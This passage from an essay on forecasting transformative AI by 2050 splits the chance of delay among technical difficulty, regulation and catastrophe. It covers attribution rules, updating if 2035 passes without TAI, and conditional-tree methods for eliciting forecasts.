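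After all these changes, the largest remaining obstacles are robots and the expansion of chips and power, which together have a 28% chance of success. The contest's definition makes robots necessary because it covers nearly all work, but TAI by the rough definition might arrive without them. Removing both steps would raise the total to 35%, well inside the panel's range. Both steps would also be much more likely to succeed with a later deadline, because an industry growing fast in 2043 could build far more robots, chip factories and power plants by 2050.

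## Dividing the probability among the causes

Regulation can be unlikely to prevent TAI and still be the most likely reason for TAI not to arrive by 2050. Someone who is nearly sure that TAI is easy to build will give a low probability to its not arriving by then, but may attribute most of that probability to a treaty. Each cause therefore needs two estimates: the probability that it keeps TAI from arriving, and its share of the total probability that TAI doesn't arrive.

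### A formula for the total

Write H for hard AI, R for regulatory stabilisation and C for catastrophe, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(no TAI) = P(H) + P(not H) × [P(R | not H) + P(not R | not H) × P(C | not H, not R)]

- P(H) is the chance that TAI would not arrive by 2050 even if nothing held it back. Timelines that assume no slowdown are estimates of this.
- P(not H) is the chance that TAI would arrive by 2050 if nothing interfered.
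- P(R | not H) is the chance, in those futures, that government controls hold AI below the transformative level through 2050.
- P(not R | not H) is the chance, in the same futures, that they don't.
- P(C | not H, not R) is the chance that a catastrophe delays TAI past 2050 when it was otherwise on course and no controls stopped it.

Suppose the probabilities for technical difficulty, regulation and catastrophe in this formula are 20%, 10% and 1%. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, TAI is too hard to build in 2,000. Regulation stops it in 800 of the other 8,000, and a catastrophe stops it in 72 of the remaining 7,200. TAI therefore fails to arrive in 2,872 futures, or 28.7%. Technical difficulty accounts for about 70% of these, regulation for 28% and catastrophe for 2.5%.

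If we lower the chance of hard AI to 8% and keep the other chances the same, the total falls to 18.0%. Technical difficulty then accounts for 44% of it, regulation for 51% and catastrophe for 5%. Regulation becomes the main cause, although governments are no more likely to act than before. Its contribution to the total rises only slightly, from 8 to 9.2 percentage points.

| Chance of hard AI | Chance of regulation if TAI would otherwise come | Total | Hard AI's share | Regulation's share | Catastrophe's share |
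|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 28.7% | 70% | 28% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 10% | 18.0% | 44% | 51% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 22.8% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| 8% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 71% | 21% | 8% |

The 10% for regulation makes the arithmetic easier to follow, but it is four times the central estimate of 2.5%, which is based on the history of treaties and the politics of AI. The lower two rows use the central estimate, and in both, technical difficulty is the main cause by a wide margin.

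### Would arrival after 2050 mostly be due to a pause?

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of a series of personal pieces by MIRI authors, argues that there is a decent chance TAI is decades away, and that people should push hard for a slowdown if that is how humanity survives. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that if AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 without a pause, then in most of the futures where it arrives later, the delay is surely not due to a pause.

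The post's author answered with some algebra. Let *p* be the chance of a pause, and suppose AGI still has a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 if there is one. Then:

P(no AGI by 2050) = 70% × *p* + 20% × (1 − *p*) = 20% + 50% × *p*

The 20% applies with or without a pause and the pause adds the rest, so the pause accounts for most of the total only if *p* is above 40%. The author's own figure for AGI by 2050 without a pause was about 95%, which changes the sum to 5% + 65% × *p*. The pause then accounts for most of the total if *p* is above 1 in 13 (the author wrote 1 in 7, which is an arithmetic error). If the pause were so strict that AGI could not arrive during it, the threshold would be 1 in 19.

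The author and the commenter disagreed only about the inputs, not the logic. The commenter put the chance of a coordinated pause lasting more than three decades at about 3%, and thought the author's 95% chance of AGI without a pause was too confident. At 3%, even a pause that completely prevented AGI would explain only 11% of the futures without AGI if we use the commenter's figure of 80% for AGI without a pause, and 36% if we use the author's 95%. A pause lasting only until 2050 would be shorter and so slightly more likely, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

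Leaving catastrophe aside, regulation outweighs hard AI when

P(R | not H) > P(H) ÷ P(not H)

which means above 25% if hard AI has a 20% chance, and above about 9% if it has an 8% chance. With regulation at 2.5%, hard AI would have to be below 2.4%. The commenter was right, then, for anyone who doubts that governments will manage a long delay. The author's conclusion needs both great confidence that TAI is easy and a fair amount of faith in treaties.

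### Who gets the credit when two causes are present

In the 20% example, if regulation is independent of hard AI, then in 2% of all futures TAI is too hard to build by 2050 and governments have also imposed controls that would have stopped it. The formula attributes these futures to hard AI because it counts hard AI first. If it counted regulation first, regulation would account for 10 of the 28.7 percentage points, raising its share from 28% to 35%, and hard AI's share would fall to 63%.

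Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. Dust gets only the extra 10.0% if smoking is counted first, but if dust is counted first, it also gets the cases that either one could have caused.

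A common remedy is to work out each factor's share in every possible order and take the average. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) explain in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that the shares change with the order but their sum doesn't, so the averages add up to the same total. Ten risk factors have over three million possible orders, so the researchers have to sample them, but three causes have only six. Averaging over all six in the 20% example gives technical difficulty 66%, regulation 31% and catastrophe 3%.

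The average is fair to every cause, but it is hard to say what it measures. A historian in 2051 would probably want to know which cause acted first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a standard example in which two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. One pulls the trigger, and the other sees this and doesn't shoot. The dictator would have died either way, yet the assassin who fired plainly killed him. According to the same encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law*, courts similarly hold people liable for a cause that pre-empts another, and never for the one it pre-empted.

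If the delay is attributed to whichever cause first prevents TAI from arriving by 2050, then a treaty that closes the laboratories in 2031 is the cause, even if the laboratories would have failed until 2060 without it. This rule nearly always attributes the delay to treaties and wars rather than technical difficulty. Difficulty slows researchers from the beginning, but it only counts as having prevented TAI by 2050 once 2050 is over.

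Someone deciding whether to support a treaty would do better with the earlier sorting rule, which asks whether TAI would have come without it. Courts use this "but-for" test in ordinary cases. If the laboratories would have failed until 2060 anyway, the treaty gets no credit. Applied strictly, though, the test also gives technical difficulty no credit, because the treaty would have prevented TAI even if it had been easy to build. Futures in which either cause would have been enough are then assigned to neither. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases. Courts hold both wrongdoers liable, but a forecaster can't count the same futures under both causes, because the shares would add up to 108%.

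| Rule, in the 20% example | Hard AI | Regulation | Catastrophe | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard AI counted first (the formula) | 70% | 28% | 2.5% | – |
| Regulation counted first | 63% | 35% | 2.5% | – |
| Average of all six orders | 66% | 31% | 3% | – |
| First cause to act | 62% | 35% | 3% | – |
| Strict but-for test | 62% | 28% | 2.5% | 8% |

*The fourth row assumes that a treaty and a catastrophe are equally likely to come first when a future has both.*

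The formula treats difficulty as the background and counts another cause only if it changed the outcome. This is the most useful choice for a forecaster. If treaties were impossible, the chance of no TAI in this example would fall from 28.7% to 20.8%, a drop of 7.9 points, which is almost exactly the 8 points the formula assigns to regulation.

### When the causes affect one another

These examples assume that the causes are independent, but they can affect one another. If transformative AI is hard to build, there are more years in which a treaty or disaster could prevent it. An incident can also lead to a treaty, and fast progress can provoke regulation or war.

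This makes it risky to take an overall forecast for a treaty and put it into the formula. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to controls that would hold AI down until 2050, but thinks they are much likelier if AI is hard: 30% in those futures, and 5% in the ones where TAI would otherwise come. With hard AI at 20%, the average is still 10%. But the formula needs the 5%:

P(no TAI) = 20% + 80% × (5% + 95% × 1%) = 24.8%

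Technical difficulty now accounts for 81% of the total probability, regulation for 16% and catastrophe for 3%. Using the overall 10% would have overstated the total by about four percentage points and nearly doubled regulation's share.

The order also matters much more than before. The probability of futures with both causes has risen from 2% to 6%, so regulation's share would be 40% if it came first.

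| Same 20% for hard AI and 10% for regulation overall | Regulation if AI is hard | Regulation if TAI would otherwise come | Total | Regulation's share, counted after hard AI | Regulation's share, counted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 28.7% | 28% | 35% |
| Hard AI gives treaties more time | 30% | 5% | 24.8% | 16% | 40% |
| Fast progress causes alarm | 6% | 11% | 29.5% | 30% | 34% |

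The middle row seems the most realistic, because a treaty signed in 2040 would need to last far less time to reach 2050 than one signed in 2028. There is also a case for the bottom row, since governments have little reason to restrict a technology that keeps disappointing, and the political activity of late 2026 followed a run of alarming progress.

Another reason to count hard AI first is that the treaty is never tested if TAI is out of reach anyway, so nobody can say whether it was strict enough to have worked. The 30% in the middle row is therefore close to meaningless as a forecast, and the formula never uses it.

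Links between disasters and treaties are easier to handle. If there is a one in three chance of a serious AI incident in time to matter, the 5% chance of lasting controls could be an average of 9% after an incident and 3% without one. The threefold ratio matches the workshop forecasts that Aldred reports. On these numbers, 60% of the successful treaties follow an incident. If incidents cause the difference, preventing all of them would lower the chance of lasting controls from 5% to 3%, and the total from 24.8% to 23.2%.

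Estimating what would happen without incidents therefore means also removing the treaties they lead to. Ferguson and colleagues make the same correction for strokes. A better diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, which changes how many more strokes treating blood pressure can then prevent. The usual calculations leave out this second effect and can be badly wrong about a factor's share when the factors are removed in a particular order. Averaging over all orders hides some of the problem because the errors partly cancel.

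Faster progress makes AI itself more dangerous but leaves less time for other disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a global catastrophe could happen, which would move some probability from catastrophe to regulation.

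The 1% for catastrophe is therefore an average over futures with very different risks, from 0.4% if TAI is due in 2030 to nearly 11% if it is due in 2045, according to the earlier illustrative calculation. The 1% also applies only to futures without a successful treaty, in which war may be more likely than usual.

### If 2035 passes without TAI

If TAI has not arrived by the end of 2035, everyone should raise their probability that it won't arrive by 2050. How the share assigned to each cause should change depends on whether a strict treaty is in force by then.

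To see why, keep the 20% for hard AI and split the other 80% by when TAI would arrive if nothing interfered: 60% by the end of 2035, and 20% between 2036 and 2050. Then add some assumptions about treaties and catastrophes:

- A strict treaty has an 8% chance of taking effect in time to be in force at the end of 2035, however hard TAI is to build. It then has even odds of lasting long enough to keep TAI out until 2050.
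- Without a treaty by 2035, a later one has a 5% chance of keeping out TAI that is due after 2035.
- A catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of delaying TAI past 2050 if TAI is due by 2035, and a 3% chance if it is due later.

These inputs give a 25% chance of no TAI by 2050, with about the same shares as the middle row of the last table.

If 2035 ends with no TAI, no treaty and no catastrophe, every future in which TAI was due by then is ruled out. The remaining possibilities are that TAI is too difficult to build by 2050 and that it is due between 2036 and 2050. Each started at 20%, so each now has a 50% chance. Adding the small chance that a later treaty or catastrophe prevents TAI brings the probability of no TAI by 2050 to 54%, nearly all of it from technical difficulty.

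With a treaty in force, the same absence of TAI is almost no evidence about how hard it is to build, because the treaty would have stopped it whether it was easy or hard. The chance that TAI is hard to build stays at 20%. The chance of no TAI by 2050 still rises to 61%, but most of that chance now depends on whether the treaty lasts.

| Situation | Chance of no TAI by 2050 | Hard AI's share | Regulation's share | Catastrophe's share |
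|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 25% | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| End of 2035, no TAI and no treaty | 54% | 93% | 5% | 3% |
| End of 2035, no TAI, strict treaty in force | 61% | 33% | 65% | 2% |

A treaty may even be evidence that TAI is easy. If governments were twice as likely to sign one in the futures where TAI was due by 2035, the treaty's existence would lower the chance of hard AI from 20% to 12.5%. But an agreement that only required audits and incident reports wouldn't have stopped anyone, so the absence of TAI would be almost as strong evidence for hard AI as it would be with no agreement.

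Forecasters who are confident of early arrival would have to change their minds the most. Someone who gives hard AI 8%, arrival by 2035 82% and later arrival 10%, with the other assumptions unchanged, starts with a 13% chance of no TAI by 2050. After an uneventful 2035 with no treaty, that chance should be 49%, not far below that of the person who started at 25%. They should also consider what else their model of AI progress got wrong, which might raise the figure further.

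The passage of time is only crude evidence, and forecasters can update before 2035. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers in advance, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would require rethinking long timelines. If both had happened by 2030 and the economy still looked ordinary in 2035, the remaining difficulty would probably lie in robots, experiments and adoption. TAI might then be only a few years off, and a 50% probability for hard AI would be too high.

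### Getting these numbers from forecasters

A forecaster who is asked only for the chance of no TAI by 2050 can give a number without revealing what it depends on. Conditional trees are a way to find out. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how the Forecasting Research Institute tested the method on a different question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

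1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the final outcome.
2. The expert names events, usually at three successive dates, that would change this probability a lot and have at least a 10% chance of happening. An event's chance can depend on an earlier event in the tree.
3. For each event, the expert estimates the probability of the final outcome if the event happens.
4. Question writers turn the events into precise questions that someone can later settle.
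5. Other forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome is with and without it.

The researchers then rank the questions by "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly never happen scores low. Interviews with 24 people produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged a selection of them, and the ones due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

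How useful a question is depends on the outcome being forecast. The superforecasters expected one of the popular questions, about restrictions on computing power, to resolve only about 0.13% of their uncertainty about extinction, but it might be one of the best questions to ask in a tree about TAI by 2050.

Such a tree might start with whether AI can replace human AI researchers by 2030, continue with whether a strict treaty is in force by 2035, and end with whether TAI arrives by 2050. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests filling in another person's tree with one's own probabilities, which shows whether two people disagree about the structure or only about the numbers. Forecasting sites can also collect these probabilities from many people. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) presents four of the extinction study's questions as conditional pairs, in which people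 forecast the final outcome twice, once for each possible answer to the question.

McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that most studies of forecasting cover periods of two years or less. Their participants also often began with inconsistent answers. For example, someone might give a strict treaty a 40% chance and say that TAI would then have an 80% chance of missing 2050. Those two answers imply at least a 32% chance of no TAI by 2050, which is inconsistent with an overall forecast of 25%. An interviewer can catch the inconsistency and ask the person to revise, but the revised forecasts can still be wrong.

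Nobody can score half of the answers, either. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for the condition that comes about, which people can check, from forecasts for the conditions that don't. The formula's second input, P(R | not H), is an especially bad case because if a treaty holds until 2050, nobody will ever learn whether TAI would have arrived without it. Forecasters can make the question easier to check by replacing "TAI would otherwise arrive" with a visible milestone, such as AI that has taken over AI research.

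Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can run the same world many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), AI models forecast events in simulated worlds, including the strategy game Freeciv. The test reveals one fact to the models, then compares the change in each forecast with the fact's actual effect across repeated runs. On a separate set of questions, the models hardly distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Their average forecast rose only from 26% to 38% as the true chance rose from 9% to 91%. Those questions were selected, so the result may not carry over to real forecasting, and it is not direct evidence about how people forecast.

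Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead anyone who wants to know what a treaty would achieve. As *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out, the probability of A given B is how likely A is if you observe B, which may differ from how likely A is if you bring B about. In the reworked example, where treaties were more likely if AI was hard, observing lasting controls would make it certain that TAI misses 2050, but in 60% of the futures with such controls, TAI would have missed 2050 without them.

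Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. If experts announce that a treaty has a 3% chance, campaigners may give up and make the forecast come true. In the LessWrong exchange on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, its author objected to putting a probability on a pause for a similar reason, arguing that people who can help decide an outcome should try to bring it about rather than predict it. The commenter replied that the 3% would be the same if he were hit by a bus tomorrow. Conditional forecasts partly avoid the dispute. Climate scientists publish temperatures for several levels of pollution without predicting which one governments will choose, and a forecaster can likewise give the chance of TAI by 2050 with a treaty and without one. But the overall chance of TAI by 2050 can't be calculated without also estimating the chance of the treaty.
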